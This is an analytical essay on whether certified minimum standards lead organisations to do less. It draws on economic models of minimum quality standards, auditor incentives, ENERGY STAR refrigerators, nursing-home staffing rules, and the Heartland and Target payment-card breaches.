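# Compliance ceilings: when certified minimum standards displace better security and safety practice

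## What a compliance ceiling is and what would show one

A minimum standard, or floor, is the lowest level of practice that a rule, contract or certificate accepts. Governments, industry bodies and large customers set such standards to improve the organisations with the weakest practice. A compliance ceiling is a minimum standard that leads organisations to do less than they did before it or would have done without it. The same standard can raise practice in one organisation and lower it in another. For example, a data-security rule might push a careless clinic to encrypt its records, while the finance director of a careful hospital cites the same rule as a reason to cut security spending to the level it requires. Organisations whose practice was below the required level before the standard came in, like the clinic, are laggards, and those above it, like the hospital, are leaders.

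Critics of certification often cite the 2013 breach at Target, an American retail chain, but it does not show that certification made Target do less to protect its network. In September 2013 an assessor certified that Target complied with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on merchants that take their cards. Intruders apparently entered its network on 12 November and stole the details of about 40 million cards. Mulligan (2014), in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, his Senate testimony as Target's chief financial officer, said that the company had met approximately 300 requirements: "Yet the reality is that our systems were breached." To show that certification reduced Target's effort, one would have to know how the company protected its network before it had to comply, or how it would have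 done so without PCI DSS. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), traces the intrusion step by step and identifies missed chances to stop the theft, but it is not a history of Target's security effort.

### Standards, audits and certificates

Formally, a standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body approves after its makers reach consensus. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes that definition from an international guide. People also use the word more loosely for statutes, contracts and insurers' questionnaires that serve the same purpose.

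ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary that two international standards bodies publish jointly, defines the terms for checking whether requirements are met. An audit is the process of obtaining information about a product, system or organisation and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the requirements are fulfilled. An attestation is a statement, which may follow an audit, that they are fulfilled. It is called a declaration if the organisation makes it about itself and a certification if an independent third party makes it. In security practice, "attestation" can mean a company's own signed form or the opinion of an auditor the company hired, so it matters who signed. It also matters what the attestation covers, which is called its scope. Target's assessor, for example, passed the part of the network that handled payment cards.

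Standards also differ in what they fix. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of an organisation's work. A prescriptive standard (they call it technology-based) fixes the action, and a performance standard fixes the result. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard requires the pipe to withstand a certain pressure and lets the maker choose the material, while a prescriptive standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. A management-system standard intervenes at the planning stage. It governs how an organisation sets, runs and reviews its own controls, but does not specify the result they must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of HACCP, an American food-safety regime under which a meat processor must list the hazards at each stage of production,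 find the points at which it can control them, set its own limit for each point and monitor it.

A ceiling would take a different form under each kind of standard. A rule that requires copper pipes can cap practice directly, because it forbids stainless steel even where stainless steel is better. Under a performance standard, a ceiling would show up as a maker of very strong pipes letting their strength fall towards the minimum needed to withstand the required pressure. A ceiling is harder to detect under a management-system standard, because the standard sets no common level of result. It would have to show up in modest targets that firms set for themselves, or in staff time that moves from security or safety work to paperwork.

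### Who pays the auditor

ISO/IEC defines a third party by its independence, meaning freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and the definition does not cover who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that in markets as different as financial accounting, food safety and environmental certification, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

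They tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, plants that disclosed a fee had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). That was less than the researchers' estimate of what the measurements alone should have cost at most plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them. The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had a technical agency recheck a fifth of the readings unannounced and, in the second year, tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the changes were introduced together, it is unclear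 how much of the effect came from paying auditors centrally and how much from the rechecks. Still, the pollution limits did not change during the experiment, and laggards moved towards them once the audits became more truthful.

### Six claims inside one slogan

"Compliance is not security" is the usual summary of cases like Target's, and SANS's *Compliant but not Secure*, a paper on breaches at companies that assessors had passed, has a version of it for a title. The slogan runs together six claims:

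- the minimum was too low;
- the organisation lapsed after the audit;
- the audit was false or shallow;
- the standard aged while threats moved;
- effort shifted from unchecked tasks to checked ones;
- leaders cut back to the line.

Only shifted effort and cutting back are strictly displacement, because in those two the standard itself causes someone to do less of something useful. The other four can occur under a standard that never made anyone's practice worse. They also need different fixes, so a government that mistakes a corrupt audit for a ceiling may scrap a standard when better auditors would have solved the problem.

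To show that a minimum is too low, an investigator has to establish that the organisation still met every requirement on the day things went wrong, and that the harm came through a gap in those requirements. Higher loss rates among organisations that only just comply than among those that do more would also be evidence. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element, so every pot could pass and some would still start fires.

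An aged standard has the same kind of gap, but the gap opened after the standard was written, so the evidence is in the dates. The signs would be steady compliance, rising losses and successful attacks that rely on methods newer than the last revision. For instance, the version of PCI DSS in force when Target passed dated from October 2010, and since 2011 the FBI had seen malware of the type that later struck Target's tills. These dates are consistent with an aged standard but don't prove that age was the problem, because the Senate staff listed requirements already in that version, such as changing default accounts, that might have hindered the intruders.

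Lapses happen over time within a single organisation, so detecting them requires measuring its practice between audits, preferably without notice, to see whether it improves before each audit and declines afterwards. Even an honest auditor cannot see that pattern from one audit a year.

Showing that an audit is false requires a second measurement of the same thing at nearly the same time, as was done in Gujarat. For particulate matter from boiler stacks, auditors under the ordinary system placed 73% of plants just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while independent rechecks found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the rechecks found 59%. Because the rechecked readings did not cluster under the limit, they counted against two explanations that Duflo and colleagues considered for the auditors' figures. One was that plants cut emissions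 only as far as the law required, which the auditors' figures alone would have seemed to show. The other was that the authorities had set the limit at the level plants already emitted.

Lapses and shallow audits can each produce what researchers call decoupling, in which an organisation holds a certificate but its daily practice does not match what the certificate describes. The certificate is misleading, but the organisation may still be doing as much as it ever did, and if so, the standard has not held it back.

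A subtler possibility is that a standard shifts effort from unchecked tasks to checked ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to drill the basic skills on the test. The argument depends on the tasks competing for the same limited attention, which is plausible for a small security team and less so for a firm that can hire. Showing this shift requires measuring tasks both on and off the auditor's checklist, in the same organisations, before and after the standard. Diverted effort would show up as improvement in the checked tasks and decline in the unchecked ones. If both improve, the standard may have brought in new money.

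Evidence that a standard led the best organisations to cut back has to come from organisations that exceeded its minimum before it took effect. Their practice must fall towards that minimum, and fall further than practice at similar organisations not covered by the standard. An internal memo proposing to drop a safeguard because the standard does not require it would help establish the motive, but one memo is little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

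### Ten invented firms

Suppose ten firms each have a practice score between 0 and 100, and a new voluntary standard certifies any firm that scores 60 or more. The table shows their scores before the standard and in three possible outcomes.

| Firm | Before | Laggards rise, leaders hold | Laggards stay put, leaders cut back | Laggards rise, leaders cut back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
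| B | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 35 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| D | 45 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| F | 65 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| G | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| H | 80 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| I | 90 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| J | 95 | 95 | 60 | 85 |
| Average | 58 | 70 | 48 | 64 |
| Firms at exactly 60 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the right-hand column the overall average rises from 58 to 64, but the five leaders' average falls from 80 to 68, and the best firm's score falls from 95 to 85. An official who reported only the overall average could fairly call the standard a success. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the field. It may well be worth making if the harm comes mostly from the weakest firms, as with shops that leak card numbers. If the harm comes mostly from a few firms that handle the most dangerous material, the same overall average could hide a serious loss.

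Bunching is an unusual concentration of organisations or products at or just above a required level. Both of the middle outcomes show it, with five firms at exactly 60. It can happen because laggards rise, so that the scores under 60 disappear and those above it stay, or because leaders cut back, so that the high scores disappear instead. Distinguishing the two requires more than a count of firms at 60. We need the whole spread of scores before and after or, better, a record of where each firm started.

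Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is just as misleading. In the column where the laggards don't change and the leaders cut back, certified firms average 60 and uncertified ones 36, even though the standard has improved no firm and the gap was larger before.

Many certificates record only a pass or a fail. Firm J, the best firm, passes at 95 and again at 60, so a register of passes would show no change even though the firm had lost more than a third of its score. To detect a ceiling, researchers need a measure that distinguishes levels of performance above the pass mark and does not come from the certifying auditor.

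Even accurate scores for every firm in both years would not show what the leaders would have done without the standard. Suppose firms I and J had been planning improvements that would have taken both to 100, but dropped the plans when the standard arrived. If their scores stay the same, a before-and-after study finds no effect, even though one firm is 10 points lower than it would have been without the standard and the other is 5 points lower. Such a study can also wrongly attribute a decline to the standard. Leaders may cut back in a bad year for budgets, with or without a standard. And if the scores are noisy, the firms that came top in the first year owe part of their rank to luck and will tend to score lower in the second.

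To show a compliance ceiling, researchers need to compare leading firms covered by the standard with leading firms that it does not cover, over the same period and on the same measure. A law that starts at different dates in different places can provide such a comparison group, and so can a size threshold that exempts some otherwise similar firms. In most cases researchers have no such group, because the standard reached the whole industry at once or because only the firms that wanted a certificate applied for one. The Gujarat experiment does not provide one either. Duflo and colleagues randomised the terms on which auditors worked, but plants in both groups faced the same pollution limits, so the results cannot show what the cleanest plants would have done without a limit.

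## What theory predicts, and where firms settle when a line is drawn

Economists have modelled minimum quality standards since the 1970s, and in the best-known model a minimum leads the top firm to raise its quality further. That result depends on buyers being able to see how good each product is. If buyers can see only whether a product passed, similar reasoning predicts a compliance ceiling.

### Models in which the leader does not cut back

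Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) analyzes markets where sellers know the quality of their work and buyers don't. If patients cannot tell good doctors from bad ones, for example, they will pay every doctor a fee that reflects average quality, which is too low to keep some of the best in practice. When those doctors leave, average quality and the fee both fall, and more good doctors leave. A licensing requirement removes the worst practitioners, so the average and the fee rise and some good doctors stay. Leland found that a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases, but that a profession allowed to set its own minimum will probably set it too high.

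Later work narrowed these conclusions. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger changed the assumption about what suppliers give up by entering the market and found that licensing is then not always desirable. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* presents a model in which a minimum standard lowers welfare by reducing the supply of skilled workers, while publishing information about workers raises welfare. None of this work shows a compliance ceiling as such. In Leland's model, for example, doctors decide whether to practise but don't choose their own quality.

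In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) models firms that first choose their quality, which buyers can see, and then compete on price. Firms pay for quality up front, and the cost does not depend on how many units they sell. In a numerical version, two firms sell to buyers whose taste for quality, *t*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer gains *tq* − *p* from paying price *p* for quality *q*, and buys nothing if neither product offers a gain. Reaching quality *q* costs a firm *q*²/2.

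If the leader's quality is *H* and the laggard's is *L*, then under price competition the leader charges 2*H*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*) and the laggard charges *L*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*). Both prices fall to zero as the two qualities converge, because buyers of near-identical products take the cheaper one, so each firm has a reason to keep its quality different from the other's. The leader raises its quality until the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost, which happens where 4(4*H*² − 3*HL* + 2*L*²) = (4*H* − *L*)³. The laggard's condition is *H*²(4*H* − 7*L*) = *L*(4*H* − *L*)³. Both conditions hold at *H* = 0.253 and *L* = 0.048.

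If a regulator sets a minimum quality of 0.08, the laggard raises its quality to that level and price competition intensifies. At the leader's existing quality of 0.253, further improvement would then add revenue at a rate of 0.260 per unit of quality and costs at a rate of 0.253, so the leader raises its quality too.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.08 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leader's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
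| Laggard's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Leader's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Laggard's price | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Share of buyers who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

The leader's quality rises by only about 2.5%, and its profit falls by 22%. The leader would therefore have good reason to oppose the minimum, even though its product already had three times the required quality. The improvement also depends on the laggard staying in business. If the minimum is above about 0.096, the laggard cannot cover its costs. If it leaves, the leader no longer needs to differentiate its product from a rival's, and it lowers its quality to 0.25, slightly below the original level.

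In this example, welfare (buyers' gains plus firms' profits) rises by about 5%. *A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition* (2011) attributes gains of this kind to two effects. The minimum raises quality, which starts too low because firms tend to design for the customer who is barely willing to buy. It also narrows the gap between products, which firms had made too wide in order to avoid competing on price.

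The welfare gain depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) models firms that compete by choosing how much to supply, and finds that a mildly restrictive minimum always reduces total welfare. With the buyers and costs of the example above, the two firms' qualities in this model are 0.252 and 0.090 without a standard. A minimum of 0.11 lowers welfare by about 1% but raises the leader's quality by about 0.001. The loss comes from the laggard's extra spending and from buyers who switch from the better product to the laggard's. So evidence that a standard did more harm than good would not show that leaders reduced their quality.

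The effect of a minimum standard also depends on the number of firms and the type of cost. Pezzino modelled three firms that compete on quantity and found that a minimum raises average quality, in contrast to earlier results for price competition among more than two firms. Crampes and Hollander (1995), in *Duopoly and quality standards*, used a different cost structure from Ronnen's. Bowblis and Ghattas (2016), in *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing*, cite Crampes and Hollander for the result that a mild standard cuts the profits of high-quality firms, which then leave the market first. If those firms left, the best practice on offer would get worse even if no firm lowered its own.

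Maxwell (1998), in *Minimum Quality Standards as a Barrier to Innovation*, added a regulator who raises the minimum after a firm has found a cheaper way to achieve quality. A firm that expects this has less reason to look for such a method, because it would keep less of the benefit. The standard would then act as a ceiling by discouraging firms from developing new practices.

### When buyers see only a pass

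Ronnen's leader raises its quality from 0.253 to 0.260 because buyers can see the difference. A certificate that records only a pass does not show buyers that difference. Suppose again that quality *q* costs a firm *q*²/2, and that the firm gains *wq* when buyers can see its quality. The firm then chooses *q* = *w*, so a leader with *w* = 1.0 chooses 1.0 and a laggard with *w* = 0.3 chooses 0.3.

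Now suppose buyers look only for a certificate, which a firm earns if its quality reaches *s* = 0.6. A firm still benefits from quality that buyers don't notice, for example by having fewer breaches to clean up. Call this benefit *vq*, where *v* is 0.4 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. A certified firm also earns a premium *P*. Without the certificate, each firm would choose *q* = *v*. Raising quality from *v* to 0.6 has a net cost of (0.6 − *v*)²/2, so a firm seeks the certificate if *P* is at least that much. The threshold is 0.02 for the leader and 0.125 for the laggard.

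| What buyers see | Leader's quality | Laggard's quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality itself | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Only the certificate, *P* below 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only the certificate, *P* from 0.02 up to 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Only the certificate, *P* of 0.125 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a premium of 0.125 or more, the laggard doubles its quality and the leader cuts its quality by 40%. No firm goes past the line at 0.6, however large the premium, because a firm at 0.9 earns the same premium as a firm at 0.6. A smaller premium leads to a worse outcome, because the leader still cuts back to the line while the laggard gives up on reaching it and does less than before.

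If buyers could not judge quality before the certificate arrived, the leader was at 0.4, and the certificate lifts it to 0.6. The ceiling appears only if the certificate replaces better information that buyers were already using, and it weakens if some buyers keep checking quality themselves. In the example, the leader stays above 0.6 as long as it keeps more than a third of the extra reward it used to get from buyers who could see its quality. Small customers who only ask for a certificate will therefore not keep a supplier above the certified minimum, but a hospital that sends its own engineers to inspect the supplier's network may.

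Certifiers could publish more detail or award grades above the pass, but they may have a commercial reason not to. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only that a seller meets a minimal standard. Suppose sellers' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A certifier that publishes exact scores does best by charging 0.25. Only the better half of sellers will pay that, so it earns an average of 0.125 per seller in the market. If it gives every seller the same certificate instead, it can charge almost 0.5, because certified products sell for the average, 0.5, and buyers assume that any seller without the certificate has the worst product. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

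### Work the auditor can check and work the auditor cannot

The pass/fail example treats practice as a single number, but a security team does many things and a standard covers only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who used the example of teachers drilling pupils for a test, modeled a worker who divides attention between tasks and cares only about the total effort. If the employer rewards only one task, the worker puts all of that attention into it. If the neglected task is essential and impossible to measure, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus, even for the task that is easy to measure. The employer can also split the job so that different people do the measurable and unmeasurable parts.

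By the same reasoning, making an audit more accurate can do harm if the audited items draw effort away from something important that no audit covers. A firm could become less safe this way while spending as much as before, even if its leaders have no wish to save money. A company that fears this could keep its threat hunters, who search the network for intruders, separate from the staff who prepare for audits.

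### Refrigerators that just pass

ENERGY STAR, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) voluntary label for energy-efficient products, comes close to the pass/fail case. A refrigerator earns the label if it uses a set percentage less electricity than federal law allows for its size and type. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) compared the efficiency of the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States between 2003 and 2011 with the federal limit and the label's requirement.

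The models clustered at two points, one just inside the federal limit and one just inside the label's requirement. When the EPA tightened that requirement from 10% below the federal limit to 15% in 2004, and to 20% in 2008, the second cluster moved with it. Few models went further than the label required unless the EPA had announced a stricter requirement, which it usually did a year ahead. Most manufacturers sold models at both points, so the clusters do not reflect a split between efficient and inefficient companies.

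Houde also estimated the premium for passing (*P* in the example). In April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models in one large retailer's data lost the label only because the requirement had changed. Their list prices fell by 1.7% to 5.9% relative to other models, depending on the statistical controls, and the prices shoppers paid fell by 0.9% to 2.9%. These relative falls occurred mostly because the other models' prices rose. When Houde left out refrigerators that had never had the label, the effect on prices paid was indistinguishable from zero in three of his four versions. Combining this with two other comparisons, he put the premium at 1% to 6%.

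Whether the ENERGY STAR label lowered the efficiency of the best models depends on what information shoppers would otherwise have used. The mandatory EnergyGuide label also estimates each model's running costs. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, Houde (2018) found that ENERGY STAR may help some buyers pay attention to energy use but may discourage others from working through the more exact figures. Some shoppers use the running costs and ignore the star, some rely on the star, and many ignore both. In Houde's *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, a label this simple can crowd out high-quality products, and he adds in his later paper that this happens if enough buyers rely on it.

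Manufacturers brought out models that met each new requirement in the same year the EPA announced it, which suggests that many of them could have exceeded the earlier requirements but saw no profit in doing so. Houde mentions that firms may also hold back improvements to keep the regulator from learning how much they can do, a motive close to Maxwell's concern.

The bunching fits the pass/fail model closely. But as with the ten invented firms, bunching alone does not show whether the label discouraged manufacturers from exceeding its standard or led them to improve models that would otherwise have only met the federal limit. Manufacturers also supplied the efficiency figures, and in 2010 a small number of models lost the label after their makers were found to have underestimated their electricity use. Some of the bunching may therefore reflect inaccurate reporting rather than the refrigerators'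 actual efficiency.

### Nursing homes above and below a staffing minimum

Nursing homes allow a better test because US inspectors record how many staff each home has, not just whether it has enough. The usual measure is hours of direct care per resident per day, counting time from registered nurses, licensed practical nurses (who have less training), and nurse aides (who have 75 hours of training and do most of the daily care).

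Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, studied a 1999 California law that raised minimum staffing from 2.7 hours to 3.2. Bowblis and Ghattas report that nearly three-quarters of homes were below the new level. Those homes added staff, without a measurable effect on other aspects of quality. Matsudaira compared them with homes that already complied, which can show whether the laggards improved but is a poor way to look for a ceiling. If the complying homes had cut staff by 0.1 hours, the cut would have looked like an extra 0.1 hours of improvement at the others.

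Chen and Grabowski (2014) added homes in other states. According to McKnight's, a trade publication for the long-term care industry, they used more than 45,000 yearly observations from 1996 to 2006, covering California, Ohio and a set of control states. Total nursing hours rose by 5% on average. But the standards counted an hour of an aide's time the same as an hour of a registered nurse's, and did not count indirect-care staff. Homes shifted towards aides and the number of indirect-care staff fell, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Residents were not clearly worse off, since severe citations from inspectors fell and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

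Chen and Grabowski also divided homes into four groups by their staffing before the change. The group with the fewest staff added registered nurses and aides, while the group with the most staff cut aides. Those cuts are direct evidence of a ceiling, and the control states strengthen that evidence because a general trend towards fewer aides should have shown up there too. However, in a state where nearly three-quarters of homes fell short of the standard, some of the best-staffed quarter may have been only just above it rather than well ahead of it.

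Bowblis and Ghattas identified leaders among nursing homes by how far their staffing was above a new state minimum. New Mexico introduced its first minimum for total nursing hours, 2.5, in August 2000, and Vermont introduced its first, 3.0, in December 2001. Of the 104 homes that stayed open throughout, 42 had been below the new minimum, 21 had been between the minimum and 10% above it, and 41 had been higher still. Compared with the middle group, the low-staffed homes added 0.31 hours and the high-staffed homes cut 0.30. The high-staffed homes had been about 0.9 hours above the minimum, so they gave up roughly a third of their margin.

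The high-staffed homes cut registered and licensed practical nurses by a combined total of about 0.10 hours, but these nurses' share of the staff stayed much the same. These homes also relied less on contract workers, who are easier to drop than employees. The low-staffed homes met the minimum largely with aides, and the share of registered and licensed practical nurses on their staff fell by about four percentage points.

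The size of the cut is in serious statistical doubt. Bowblis and Ghattas sorted homes by their own earlier staffing, which inspectors had recorded only two or three times per home. Some homes were at each extreme because of luck or a recording error, and their figures would have drifted back towards the middle even without the law. The two results, a rise of 0.31 and a fall of 0.30, are nearly symmetrical, as one would expect if drift explained a good part of both. Bowblis and Ghattas found no difference in trends between the groups before the law, but that check would not reveal the problem because they used the same years to sort the homes. Other studies support the rise among laggards more than the fall among leaders.

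Even if the best-staffed homes did cut back, their residents may not have suffered. Bowblis and Ghattas looked at four measures of harm and found no significant worsening at these homes. Two of the measures improved. The share of residents who developed contractures, a stiffening that comes from not moving the limbs, fell by 7.7 percentage points, and the share newly placed in physical restraints fell by 5.0 points. Park (2007), in *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care*, used changes in state rules nationwide between 1998 and 2001. She found that tighter rules affected staffing mainly at homes below or close to the new level, while the use of restraints and the number of deficiencies fell at homes of every type. Perhaps the best-staffed homes had more staff hours than they needed. These measures may also miss what the extra staff had been doing, such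 as talking to residents.

Neither model neatly explains why a home would cut back under a law it already satisfied, because the law did not reward homes for passing. One possible reason is that the earlier federal rule required "sufficient" staff but gave no figure for total hours. A cautious manager might have stayed well above what seemed necessary in case an inspector disagreed. Once the state published a number, that manager knew how much would be enough.

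A minimum's effect on laggards also depends on what it counts. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, a national study of nursing homes from 1996 to 2005, found that requiring an extra half-hour of licensed nurses' time raised the quality of care by 25%, mostly because low-quality homes improved. Minimums for direct-care staff had no significant effect on quality. California raised its staffing minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours in 2018. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared the state's homes with those in neighbouring states and found that staffing rose by 4.8%. Only 3 of 13 quality measures improved, two of them on weak statistical evidence.

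Florida made the opposite change in 2022, lowering the required aide time from 2.5 hours to 2. Peterson and Jester (2025), in *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*, found that average aide time fell from 2.55 hours in April 2021 to 2.33 in October 2022, while emergency visits and hospital admissions rose. Average aide time had been only just above the old minimum, so the rule was probably keeping staffing at many homes higher than it would otherwise have been. However, the pandemic strained nursing-home staffing everywhere in those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the law's.

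### Childcare centres and household electricity

A minimum can also change average quality by changing who stays in the market. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, followed American childcare centres and local markets as states changed rules such as the number of children allowed per member of staff. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. They measured quality by voluntary accreditation from a professional association, which has stricter requirements than a state licence. Centres in richer areas still sought this higher standard when the minimum became stricter, which is consistent with Ronnen's model. Some families in poorer areas lost a centre altogether, and the average quality of the remaining centres would not reflect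 that loss.

The closest thing to a randomised test of whether better performers fall back towards the norm comes from household electricity use. Schultz and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notices at about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut their use, while those that had used less increased theirs.

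On its own, that rise could be the same statistical drift that makes the nursing-home figures hard to interpret. But the researchers also gave a random half of the households a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less electricity than average and frowned if they had used more. Low users who got the smile kept their use roughly the same. Both groups of low users were equally prone to drift, so drift cannot explain the difference between them. The average was not a legal minimum, and no one had to pass an audit. A household that uses a little more electricity also gives up much less than a company that dismantles a safeguard. Still, learning the average seems to have been enough to move low users towards it, unless they were also told that they were doing well.

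## Payment cards: companies breached after passing PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the card companies' data-security standard, should be a good place to look for a compliance ceiling, because a company either passes or fails and gets no higher grade for doing more. The Star Tribune reported in *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) that Visa and MasterCard keep the lists of merchants and their assessors secret, so shoppers cannot see whether a company has passed.

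Visa developed the first version of PCI DSS, released in December 2004, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Two years later Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard since. It applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, including banks. Its 12 main requirements include protecting stored card data, controlling access to it and testing security regularly.

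### How a merchant shows that it complies

Merchants report to their banks, and the banks report to the card companies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes three kinds of check. Every merchant must fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which software from an approved scanning vendor probes its systems from the internet. Merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year, and some with 1 to 6 million, must also have an on-site audit, in which a Qualified Security Assessor examines their systems and interviews their staff.

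For most merchants, compliance depends largely on their own attestation. The longest merchant questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues estimated that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. Most of the others concern company policies or features that nobody can check from outside.

A merchant that stops sending its bank these reports risks losing the account it uses to take card payments. The card companies may also fine a merchant whose non-compliance leads to a breach. US federal law does not require compliance. Some states, including Minnesota and Nevada, refer to PCI DSS in their laws, but Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for answering the questionnaire untruthfully. A breach is expensive whether or not the merchant complied. Target reported total costs of $248 million from its 2013 breach, according to beSpacific.

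### Hannaford and Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month for about 250,000 customers. Trustwave, a large assessor, certified it in April 2008. Thieves began taking card records around June, or possibly in May, according to Dark Reading. Heartland learned of the theft only after Visa and MasterCard noticed suspicious activity, and announced it in January 2009. Vijayan (2010), in *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough*, puts the loss at 130 million cards, more than in any earlier breach.

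The intruders had planted software that copied card data as it crossed Heartland's network. Thieves had already used this kind of program, called a sniffer, against Hannaford, a supermarket chain whose breach became known in 2008. PCI DSS required companies to encrypt card data sent over public networks such as the internet, but not at every step inside their own networks. A company could therefore meet the encryption rules and still leave card numbers readable to a sniffer, which is evidence that the minimum was too low.

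It is less clear that Heartland met the other requirements. The intruders had to get into the network before they could run a sniffer, and PCI DSS has rules on firewalls, malicious software and monitoring that should make getting in harder. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, insisted that the company had every required control. But he also called its audits "of no value whatsoever" in an interview quoted in SAP Blogs' *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach*. If he was right about the audits, they are not evidence that Heartland complied.

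Carr told the Star Tribune that Trustwave's assessors had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. A former Trustwave assessor described completing about one assessment a week, under a bonus scheme that could pay $30,000 to $50,000 on top of a $100,000 salary for producing as many reports as possible. As with the Gujarat plants, the companies under audit paid the auditor. The newspaper counted at least six companies besides Target that were breached after Trustwave had cleared them. However, Trustwave had done thousands of assessments, so some of its clients would probably have been breached even if its audits were good.

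Carr blamed the auditors but defended the standard. "There has to be a lowest-common-denominator set of rules," he said, adding that PCI DSS was what a sensible person would write. He also said that even a correct assessment would not have stopped the breach. His remedy was end-to-end encryption, which keeps card data unreadable from the card swipe until the data reaches the payment processor or bank. By his account, Heartland began working on this immediately after the Hannaford breach. If so, a certified company was already trying to do more than the standard required before it discovered its own breach.

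### Target and Neiman Marcus

In November 2013, two months after Target passed its assessment, intruders got into its network through a contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff reconstructed the attack from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic examination. Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration company in Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. The intruders apparently sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login details. They then moved from the edge of Target's network to the tills by a route the staff could not establish. Software on the tills copied card data from memory, and a second program sent the data to servers outside the company.

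The table compares each step with what PCI DSS required at the time. The first three rows follow the Senate staff's analysis. The fourth draws on James Huguelet, a PCI consultant quoted in CIO's *After Target, Neiman Marcus breaches, does PCI compliance mean anything?* (2014).

| Step in the attack | What PCI DSS required | Did Target fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders log in as the contractor | A second proof of identity, besides a password, for remote access to the payment network | Perhaps not, because the billing system was not part of the payment network |
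| They may have used a software product's default account to move around | Change or remove unneeded default accounts | Possibly, but how they got the password is unknown |
| They install software on the tills | Monitor critical system files for changes | Possibly, although the assessor had passed Target |
| The software reads card data in the tills' memory | No encryption from the moment of the swipe | No, the gap was in the standard |

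Target's security team also failed to react when its FireEye malware-detection system raised urgent alerts, first when the intruders installed the program that would send the data out and again when they updated it. The team had not allowed the system to delete malware automatically. The alerts came about two months after the September assessment, so even a perfect audit could not have observed the team's failure to respond.

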